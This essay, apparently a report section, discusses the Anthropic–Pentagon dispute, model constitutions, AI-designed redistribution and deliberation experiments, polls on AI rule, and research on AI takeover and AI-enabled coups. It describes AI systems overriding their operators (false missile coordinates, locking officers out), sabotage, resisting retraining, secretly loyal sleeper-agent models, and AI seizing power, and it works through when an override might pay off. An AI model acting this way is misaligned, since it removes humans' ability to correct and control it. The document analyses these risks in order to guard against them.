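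The parties have not announced a settlement. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

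### Contract, policy and training

In much of the public argument, people confused three kinds of limit. A contract term is a promise by the customer. A company policy is the supplier's decision about what to sell and on what conditions. A trained disposition is a tendency of the model itself, such as refusing to help plan a massacre.

| Limit | Who can change it | What happens if an officer makes a forbidden request |
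|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Both parties, by agreement | Claude may well comply. The Pentagon has broken its promise, and Anthropic may never find out |
| Company policy | Anthropic | Nothing immediately, but Anthropic may refuse the next contract |
| Trained disposition | Anthropic, by training a new model | Claude may refuse, even if the contract allows the request |

The two limits in dispute reflected Anthropic's policy, but they bound the Pentagon only as contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Deleting them would not have changed any of Claude's answers. If training has made Claude refuse to fly an armed drone by itself, it will still refuse under a contract that permits every lawful use.

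The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The version for national security users only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The refusal that the government's lawyers cited most involved the commercial version, which in 2025 refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

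### Michael's complaint

Michael has objected to both Claude's dispositions and Anthropic's terms. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he told CNBC in the spring that Claude had a "different policy preference" built into it, and that soldiers could therefore receive ineffective weapons and body armour. He pointed to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to think and behave.

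In November he gave CNBC a different reason. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits still in dispute in February. A new contract could resolve this complaint, but only a different model would remedy an unwanted disposition.

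The complaint about dispositions is partly right. Anthropic did train standards into Claude, and a military has good reason to ask what they are. But every developer shapes its models, so any model the Pentagon buys will have some set of values, though the Pentagon can choose which. Even a model trained to help with anything lawful would have a policy preference, which is to obey whoever gives the orders.

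There is less support for the harm that Michael described. Anthropic told the California court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions, and Lin treated this as undisputed. Claude's dispositions also evidently did not stop it from being useful in a war, since the Pentagon kept using it in its bombing campaign in Iran after designating Anthropic a risk, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

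### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses an AI but cannot remove Amodei. This argument doesn't depend on sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it means no harm.

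If the military defended a base against drones with software from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, the defence would have to satisfy all five lists, and officers might discover a conflict only when the drones arrived. Michael swore that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits themselves, but a commander could still reasonably object to having to make that call.

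Anthropic's argument against autonomous weapons was largely about reliability. Amodei said Claude could not yet do the job dependably, and the maker of a product often knows best how it fails. An engine manufacturer can similarly refuse to approve its engine for a certain altitude without claiming authority over the air force. If the Pentagon fielded an autonomous weapon because it wrongly believed Claude could tell soldiers from civilians, Anthropic would not need moral authority to point out the factual error.

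The reliability argument no longer applies, however, once a model is reliable enough. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company may decline a sale because of its values, but it has no special claim to have them prevail over the government's.

A company gains little power by declining a sale if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he could. OpenAI, which also works for the Pentagon, published principles in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the Pentagon accepted those limits from OpenAI, it is hard to see why similar limits made Anthropic a danger.

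The wording could still matter a great deal, because someone has to decide whether a system is "directing" a weapon or only advising the person who fires it. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI's limits also strengthen one part of the Pentagon's argument. If every leading developer set the same limits, the government would have no other leading developer to turn to, and the companies together really would hold a veto.

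On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a limit of "any lawful use" gives little protection when the law is out of date. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst needs two hours to build a profile of one person from records the government may lawfully hold. Profiling 260 million adults would take 520 million hours, a year's work for 260,000 analysts. Lawmakers had little reason to forbid something so impractical. If a model can build each profile for ten cents, the whole project costs $26 million and remains lawful.

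The Pentagon can answer that Congress should then change the law, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for a statute. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what should happen before Congress acts. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions language in a defence bill that would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. This would protect a supplier that refuses to help with surveillance, but it wouldn't stop the government from finding a more willing one.

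### What the developers publish

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, while Amodei and Michael were exchanging emails. It covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public. The company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so Claude Gov may not follow it in every respect.

The constitution allows Claude to refuse a task that it judges seriously wrong, even if Anthropic requests it. Claude is meant to act like a conscientious objector, who declines to fight but does not sabotage the army. It should say openly that it is refusing, and it must not hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best. A model that followed this rule might refuse to design a weapon, but it would not do what Michael feared and secretly design a bad one, although a written rule doesn't prove that the model obeys it.

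The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, one of which forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Anthropic reasons that people who tried to seize power in the past needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom refused. AI could remove that check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials, so Claude should refuse as they might have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold the powerful to account, and how much the plan relies on secrecy.

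Anthropic is much stricter about what Claude may do beyond refusing. Claude may argue against a decision, but it must not deceive the people who legitimately oversee it, sabotage their work, escape their control, or resist being shut down or retrained. For now, these limits take priority over Claude's own wider moral judgement. Anthropic admits that they apply even when resisting would be the right thing to do.

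OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's basic rules come first, followed by the instructions of businesses that build products on the model and then those of users. In the late 2025 editions, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or for creating weapons of mass destruction, and told the models not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing law and morality.

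Both companies therefore want models that can refuse an order but will not act on their own initiative. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, and OpenAI more on explicit rules and ranks. A general would probably find OpenAI's approach more predictable. Anthropic's is more likely to catch an atrocity that nobody thought to list, though it may also produce more refusals that nobody can explain.

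### Refusing and overriding

Suppose a president orders a strike that a model predicts will kill thousands of civilians for no military gain. The model would refuse by declining to help choose the targets, and it would override the president by sending the missiles false coordinates or locking the officers out of the system. After a refusal, people can still reconsider the strike or carry it out without the model, but an override takes that decision away from them.

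The distinction no longer holds when nobody can replace the model in time. If a model in charge of missile defence refuses to fire at an incoming missile, its refusal is the final decision. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on a single supplier, and also a reason to keep models out of such positions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have kept Claude out of some of them.

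The main argument for forbidding a model to override people is that nobody can yet verify its values. Suppose a model strongly objects to an order and is right with probability q. Suppose also that overriding the order would prevent 100 units of harm if the model is right but cause 400 if it is wrong, because a machine that takes control by mistake is hard to stop. Refusing would prevent only 30 if the model is right, since someone else may carry out the order, and would cause 30 if it is wrong.

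| Chance that the model is right (q) | Expected benefit of refusing | Expected benefit of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −100 |
| 80% | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 30 = 27 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75 |

With these invented figures, overriding is the better choice when q is above about 84%. A very good model might pass that threshold, but its developers can't reliably tell whether it does. Its behaviour in tests is an imperfect guide, because the 20 models in Chupilkin's experiment became much less willing to start a war when a sentence mentioned a test. The model's own confidence doesn't help either, because a model with terrible values could be just as confident.

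Both sides in the dispute relied on a version of this premise. The Pentagon called Claude a black box that might contain hidden biases, and Anthropic said it was too unreliable to kill people without supervision. If both were right, they had strong reasons not to let Claude overrule a president.

The objection is that this leaves power with the operator. A ruler who plans an atrocity loses one model's help but can look for another model. A model that accepts correction also will not resist retraining, so an operator with the means to retrain it can remove its refusals, which no army can do to a conscript overnight. The constitution addresses part of this problem, since it requires Claude to stop helping if someone steals it or bypasses Anthropic's official procedures for training it. Even then, Claude should not fight back against the people who control it.

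A lawful order would be a harder case. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act and won in court, Anthropic might have had to supply a version of Claude retrained to object less. Anthropic's principles would have allowed Claude to protest against the retraining but not to resist it.

When thousands of soldiers receive a terrible order, each has to decide whether to obey, and some may refuse. Copies of a single AI model share the same training, so they are likely to make the same choice. That could make a well-trained model a stronger obstacle to an AI-assisted coup than soldiers have been, but if the copies all obey, there could be no obstacle at all. The outcome depends on the developer and on anyone who can force the developer to change the model, so people who fear a bad operator can't rely on the model alone to protect them.

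## Redistribution designed by AI, and what people choose when asked

A country could let the people affected by a policy vote on the AI's goal, instead of trusting a developer's values. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried this on a small scale in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), one of the closest experiments so far to a vote on machine-made policy. They trained an AI to invent a rule for sharing out money, then asked players whether they preferred it to rules that people had designed.

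### The investment game

Four strangers played online for a bonus that depended on how many coins they earned. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version of the game. Chance decided who was rich. Players privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

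If everyone gets an equal share, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 coins. So each player earns most by contributing nothing, although the group would be richest if everyone contributed everything.

The AI competed with three rules taken from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns to each player 1.6 times their contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a poor player who gives 2 coins out of 4 earns as much as a rich one who gives 5 out of 10.

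In the invented round below, the players contribute 15 coins and the fund grows to 24.

| | Rich player | Poor player A | Poor player B | Poor player C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins received | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coins contributed | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Payout, strict egalitarian | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Payout, libertarian | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Payout, liberal egalitarian | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The rich player also keeps 5 coins, and ends the round with 11, 13 or 9. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, that player would have done better by contributing nothing and keeping all 10. In the experiment, poor players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule but rich ones did not, which left less to share out.

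### Training on predicted votes

Training the AI on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so Koster and colleagues first built virtual ones. These were neural networks that learned from earlier games to predict how much a person would contribute next. A formula then predicted how each virtual player would vote:

Probability of preferring rule A to rule B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.4d</sup>)

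Here d is the player's total payout under A minus the total under B, divided by the number of coins the player receives each round. Suppose A pays a player 2 coins more than B over the whole game. For a poor player who receives 4 coins a round, d is 0.5 and the chance of a vote for A is 67%. For the rich player, d is 0.2 and the chance is 57%. Moving a coin from the rich player to a poor one therefore tends to gain more predicted votes than it loses. The researchers used this formula because payouts relative to the coins a player receives each round had best predicted how real people voted in pilot games.

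The AI then played millions of simulated games and adjusted its rule to win more of these predicted votes. It trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten every other mixture of the three human rules in a simulated tournament.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If poor player C had put in 1 coin instead of 2, the liberal egalitarian rule would still have paid C about 2 coins, while the AI's rule would have paid almost nothing.

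### How people voted

New groups of people played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted on which to use in a final paid game. Each rule's chance of being used matched its share of the votes, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance. This gave players no reason to vote strategically.

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
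| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Human referees | 62% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give too little to poor players who had contributed most of what they had. They had far less training data than the AI, though a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment.

The 55% average includes a weaker result under high inequality. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule won about 65% of the vote when all players received the same number of coins, but only 47%, statistically a tie, when inequality was greatest and redistribution mattered most.

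Players also didn't know which rule came from an AI. They judged the rules by what they earned and saw others earn, and nobody asked them whether a machine should make the rules. Koster and colleagues say players might have preferred human referees if they had known.

### What majority approval leaves out

Koster and colleagues present voting as a way to avoid building their own values into the system. Voting spared them from deciding how much equality is worth compared with growth, but they still chose majority approval as the goal, decided who could vote, and gave every vote equal weight. A system designed to maximize the group's total wealth would have looked for the rule that led players to contribute the most, even if most players disliked it. Either system could correct mistakes about how to reach its goal, but not determine which goal was right.

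The researchers trained another AI with virtual players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, this version paid mostly the three poor players and neglected the rich one. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off, including the poor majority. In a direct comparison, 57% of players preferred the original AI's rule. The rich player had some protection because the others needed those 10 coins, but many real minorities have nothing the majority needs so badly.

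Counting votes also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a policy takes £100 from each of 40 people and gives £50 to each of 60 others. It wins by 60 votes to 40, although the group as a whole loses £1,000.

The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, the "tyranny of the majority". They think the danger is smaller in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. For wider use, they suggest changing the AI's objective to protect minorities, much as the law does. That seems sensible, but somebody would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and a simple majority vote would be a poor way to do it. Protecting minorities among the voters also wouldn't help people who have no vote. In the earlier example of a war, an AI that maximized the approval of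 a country's citizens would value foreign civilians only as much as those citizens did.

Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government". They want AI to help develop policies and elected officials to decide whether to carry them out. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar later work, including auctions and tax policies designed with machine learning.

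### The Habermas Machine

People can vote between two rules for sharing coins, but in most political disputes they first have to work out what they could agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to help with this. It is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

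Groups of about five people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and showed the leading drafts to the group. The members then ranked those drafts themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote new versions for another vote.

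The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups and choosing one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

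The machine's win is respectable, but the human mediators were amateurs, and they had no chance to revise their statements in response to criticism, which had clearly improved the machine's. The machine's greatest practical advantage was speed, since it took seconds rather than minutes.

Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups that unanimously agreed on which side to take rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase among people who only read one another's opinions. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

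By the researchers' measure, the machine's statements represented dissenters fairly. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Still, people's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. They found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But the machine cannot check facts, so if everyone in a group shares a false belief about crime, it may write a clear and popular statement of that belief.

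### What later studies have added

The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and current models could handle far more opinions at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them, so people could inspect the statements at each stage. Without a structure like this, it would be very hard to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included any that the machine had made up. A large group might also end up with a bland statement that offended nobody. If the model predicts preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, it will in effect miscount their votes.

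Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. A system that searches for the most agreeable wording could therefore interfere with the free exchange it is meant to support. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues had responded to a similar worry by arguing that a statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

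Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that any picture of a group's will depends partly on the method used to produce it, so there is no single will for a machine to find. They would use AI tools to guide people's thinking, never to make binding decisions. They cite "Franchise", a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one chosen voter and decides who will run the country. The Habermas Machine also predicts votes, but its users then cast real ones and can reject what it wrote.

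That takes time, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that faster mediation doesn't reduce participants' reading and writing. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. But people may not want this kind of help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, any common ground found will be among people who trust the AI.

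### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

In January 2019, IE University in Spain asked 2,500 adults in several European countries about machine rule more directly. A quarter of them would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to the university's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*.

The university's 2021 survey asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, as Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* puts support at over 60% among those aged 25 to 34. But 69% of people in the United Kingdom opposed the idea,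 as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany.

The question combined two proposals, and someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians might have said yes to both. It also covered only some of the seats, so a supporter could still have wanted people to hold a majority. With about 250 people surveyed per country, the margin of error for each national figure is around six percentage points even for a perfectly random sample, so German opinion may have been evenly split. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, when few people had asked an AI for advice.

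Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quotes Oscar Jonsson of IE University, who linked the 2021 result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". He may be right, but such a decline would explain why people want to get rid of politicians better than why they would want an algorithm. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% of Europeans preferred a human boss to a flawless AI.

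### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, surveys people around the world about AI in a series called Global Dialogues. In 2025, about 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The share was almost the same, 36.6%, in the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Those participants also strongly preferred AI that would help them understand issues and make their own choices.

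The project's best-known figure is harder to interpret. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that the same research found 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. These claims differ because some people may trust both. If the second version is right, the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

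People are also much more likely to distrust the companies that make AI chatbots (36.9%) than the chatbots themselves (15.5%), according to Agnew, the project's research director. This is odd, since a company can change its chatbot's answers, as xAI did with Grok. A survey that asked whether a particular company's system should make national decisions might find much less support.

### Polls on human control in 2026

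Few people want to leave specific decisions to a machine. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about decisions such as whom to hire, lend to, admit to college or release on parole, and who should get a medical procedure first. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make these decisions unsupervised, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved. For parole, 26% would let it assist. The survey used an online panel weighted to resemble the population, so its figures are less certain than those from a random sample.

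Of these people, 72% had used a major AI tool and 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, so they were not simply hostile to it. British opinion looks similarly cautious. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of more than 2,000 adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% considered AI dangerous and thought the public sector should not use it.

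Proof that AI was better might not change many people's minds. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would want to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than people. 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone and 81% wanted both. Wanting both can be rational, because a doctor might catch some of the AI's mistakes. But if so few people would rely on a more accurate AI alone to read a scan, it is hard to assume that they would let AI govern because it makes fewer errors.

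An AP-NORC poll of September 2026 offers the clearest contrast with the surveys about politicians. About eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About four in ten trusted neither major party on AI. These groups add up to about 120%, so at least about two in ten adults trusted neither party on AI but still thought it important to keep AI under human control.

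"Human control" is a vague phrase, and the poll did not ask about AI politicians. Some respondents may have been thinking of killer robots, and one truck driver mentioned the film *Terminator*. A person could consistently want AI to write the budget and want people to be able to switch it off. The poll is good evidence that Americans would object to a machine nobody could overrule, but weaker evidence about how much they would let a supervised machine decide.

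### Why distrust is not consent

Someone who trusts a chatbot more than a politician may just have very little trust in politicians, so greater trust in the chatbot doesn't mean that person has agreed to be governed by AI. Family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI chatbots for trust in the Global Dialogues, and that result isn't taken as consent to government by doctors.

Agreeing that AI "could" make better decisions is also a judgement about ability. People can think a neighbour would manage their money better than they do without giving the neighbour access to their bank account. To consent to machine rule, they would need to know what the machine could decide, who could change it and how they could take the power back. The questions about replacing politicians didn't specify most of this, so two people who said yes may have had very different governments in mind.

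An answer to a pollster also has no consequences, whereas the players in the redistribution experiment had tried both rules and knew that their votes could affect their earnings. A country could come closer to those conditions by trying an AI-designed policy in one region, publishing who controlled the system, and then letting residents vote to keep or abandon it. The vote would show whether residents approved of the arrangement, though it would not settle whether their approval gave a machine the right to rule.

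## Seizure of power by an AI or by people using AI

Players in the redistribution experiment could vote against the AI's rule, but nobody could vote out a ruler who had seized power and no longer needed anyone's cooperation to keep it. AI safety researchers have long worried about AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control of a country or the world against people's wishes. Some also worry about human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI that obeys them to do the same.

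In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that a human ruler might be worse than an AI one, though most people would probably assume the opposite. Davidson, who works at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the essay as a rough note to get feedback.

### Why an AI might be the better tyrant

Davidson argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that everyday life often still does. Developers, by contrast, reward language models for seeming honest, kind and helpful, and they can watch a model much more closely than a society can watch a child. Davidson finds current models more patient and less selfish than people, and he expects a randomly chosen future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

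But neither ruler would be a random choice, since most people would never try to take over the world. Davidson thinks this selection could lower the expected value of AI rule more than that of human rule, because we know much less about what future AIs will value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people would be worth 60 to the world as rulers and 20% would be worth 30. Suppose also that 80% of AIs would be worth 80 and 20% would be worth 0. The average AI would then be better than the average person, at 64 against 54. But if only those worth less than 40 would seize power, a human who did so would be worth 30 and an AI would be worth 0.

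Davidson then questions whether that condition holds. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals than on their respect for law and other people's freedom, and an AI with admirable goals might take over to achieve them. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good values. If an AI's acceptance of human control were unrelated to how good its values are, the AI that seized power would still be worth 64 on average. Davidson expects the truth to be somewhere in between.

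The struggle for power could also select very strongly for bad traits in humans. Someone who wants absolute power is likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be vengeful or sadistic. He grants that some people are ruthless only because it helps them rise, and might behave better once nobody could threaten them. He also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous blunders than an AI would, for example in an exchange of threats, although a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them.

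Davidson's biggest reservation about AI rulers is that developers may train future models differently. Text from the internet is running out, so more training may consist of tasks that software can grade, such as programming. Such training rewards a model for making steady progress and skipping whatever the task doesn't require, and does little to make it kind. An AI with such drives might not be cruel, but it could use most of the world's resources for something that people would find worthless. Davidson still leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

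### Is the kindness real?

Many commenters on the LessWrong forum disagreed with the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objected that a very capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. Rewarding good behaviour would then not distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that is waiting for an opportunity to take over.

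Another reader replied that a model which plays a kind character in every relevant situation is kind. That seems fair for the situations we can observe, but ruling the world is very different from answering questions, and developers can only simulate it. Some language models became less warlike when a sentence mentioned a test, so behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real rule.

Evan, a commenter who posts as evhub, argued that the answer depends on how hard alignment is. He thought Davidson would probably be right if developers mostly trained models to predict text and then added a little human feedback. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results, which would make good values harder to instil. Davidson asked whether that would make a takeover worse or only more likely. Evan said both, because the difficulty that leads an AI to seize power also affects what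 it does afterwards.

Davidson is also confident that an AI would care about things people can recognize, since people and AIs seem to divide the world into similar concepts. Readers replied with cases in which a system learned the wrong goal, such as a program that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers. These cases are good evidence that training can produce the wrong goals, but weaker evidence that those goals would be alien, because a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The commenter who raised the problem conceded this, but expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand.

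### Extinction and permanence

An AI that took over might also kill everyone because they were in its way, even if it had nothing against them. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that is incompatible with human survival. Human tyrants, by contrast, usually want other people around, if only to obey or admire them.

One reader doubted that this would protect us, because past conquerors needed other people's cooperation and we don't know what Hitler would have done if he could have replaced anyone with a machine. A dictator might find AI companions funnier and more loyal than people and see little reason to keep the rest of humanity alive. Other commenters thought some human rulers could be worse than extinction, because people have hurt one another out of revenge, envy, religious conviction and enjoyment.

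Even so, a world with living people in it can improve. Several readers thought human takeover would be easier to recover from than AI takeover, since a dictator can die or have a change of heart, and a successor may be kinder. Davidson replied that a dictator would ask a superintelligent AI how to make the regime last. The AI might be able to stop the dictator from ageing, which would remove the most reliable limit on tyranny so far. Human takeover is therefore easier to recover from, but this advantage shrinks as the dictator's technology improves.

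The comparison also depends on which people would take control. One commenter argued that poor security would make human takeover worse, because the people in control might be those willing to steal a model. With good security, they would more likely be a company's leaders or a government. Another reader wasn't confident that even control by the United States government would turn out well.

### Rulers who need nobody

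Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has limited rulers until now. Anthropic's rule against illegitimate seizures of power rests on the same worry. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that AI could also replace the workers who keep the economy going. If machines did these jobs and obeyed one person, strikes and mutinies would be much less effective. The ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup.

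The danger they describe can take several forms. AI systems throughout the government and army might openly answer to a single leader. They might appear to serve the public while being secretly loyal to whoever arranged their training, and pass that loyalty on to the systems they helped build. Or a handful of executives or officials might have sole access to AI far better at strategy and weapons design than anything their opponents had.

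Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so secret loyalty isn't pure speculation. Getting one past a military's security checks would be harder than building one in a laboratory, but the checks would protect little if the company being inspected understood AI much better than the inspectors did.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggests that AI openly loyal to a leader might be enough for a coup. A president could say that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the American Constitution, which divides control of the military, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. The leader might seldom have to use such an army. Courts and protesters would matter less each year as it became obvious that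 nobody could make the leader obey them.

Filan asked why arms manufacturers hadn't already used their weapons to seize power. Davidson knew of no case where one had, and pointed out two obstacles. The weapons needed soldiers to operate them, and the soldiers were committed to the rule of law. The military also bought from many companies. Neither obstacle would remain if one AI company supplied weapons that operated themselves.

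People might also lose the protection they get from being needed as workers. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because countries benefited from having educated, free citizens. A country whose machines did the work would need such citizens less, so power could become concentrated without a coup. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar as doubting that checks and balances developed for people will automatically work at the speed of AI.

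Any estimate of how likely this is remains guesswork. Davidson said on AXRP that he ranks coups just behind AI takeover in importance, but thinks extra work on coups would do more good because fewer people work on them. He ranks them above AI-assisted bioterrorism, partly because many more people want power than want everybody dead. This is a reasonable argument about motives, but many people who want power would never stage a coup.

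### Safeguards and their opponents

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, monitor what AI systems do and stop insiders from tampering with training. They also want developers to disclose what their models can do, so that nobody has a dangerous capability in secret. They favor technical limits on how customers can use a model, as well as government oversight. They hope powerful people will agree to these measures early, while none of them knows who would otherwise end up with the most power.

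The three researchers accept that a leader who is planning a coup could remove the safeguards first. But they argue that some safeguards would take more than one person to remove, and that many leaders might never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear chance of success. Both points are plausible, though they apply better to an opportunist than to someone who has been planning for years.

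Some readers of their summary on LessWrong worried that people would use the safeguards to gain power. A president who feared a coup by an AI company could put allies in charge of it and call this oversight. Another reader replied that it is better to team up with everyone else to prevent any coup, since an ally may turn on you and very few people can win a contest for total power. Someone else pointed out that hackers could also alter a model's training, so good security matters even if everyone in charge is trustworthy.

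Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup, as Anthropic does. One reader suggested never producing a version that obeys every request, even for internal use. Davidson and his colleagues favour this kind of training, but another reader warned that an AI which enforced its own values could be impossible to correct if those values were wrong. An AI that people can always correct is safer in that respect, but it is also more useful to someone trying to seize power.

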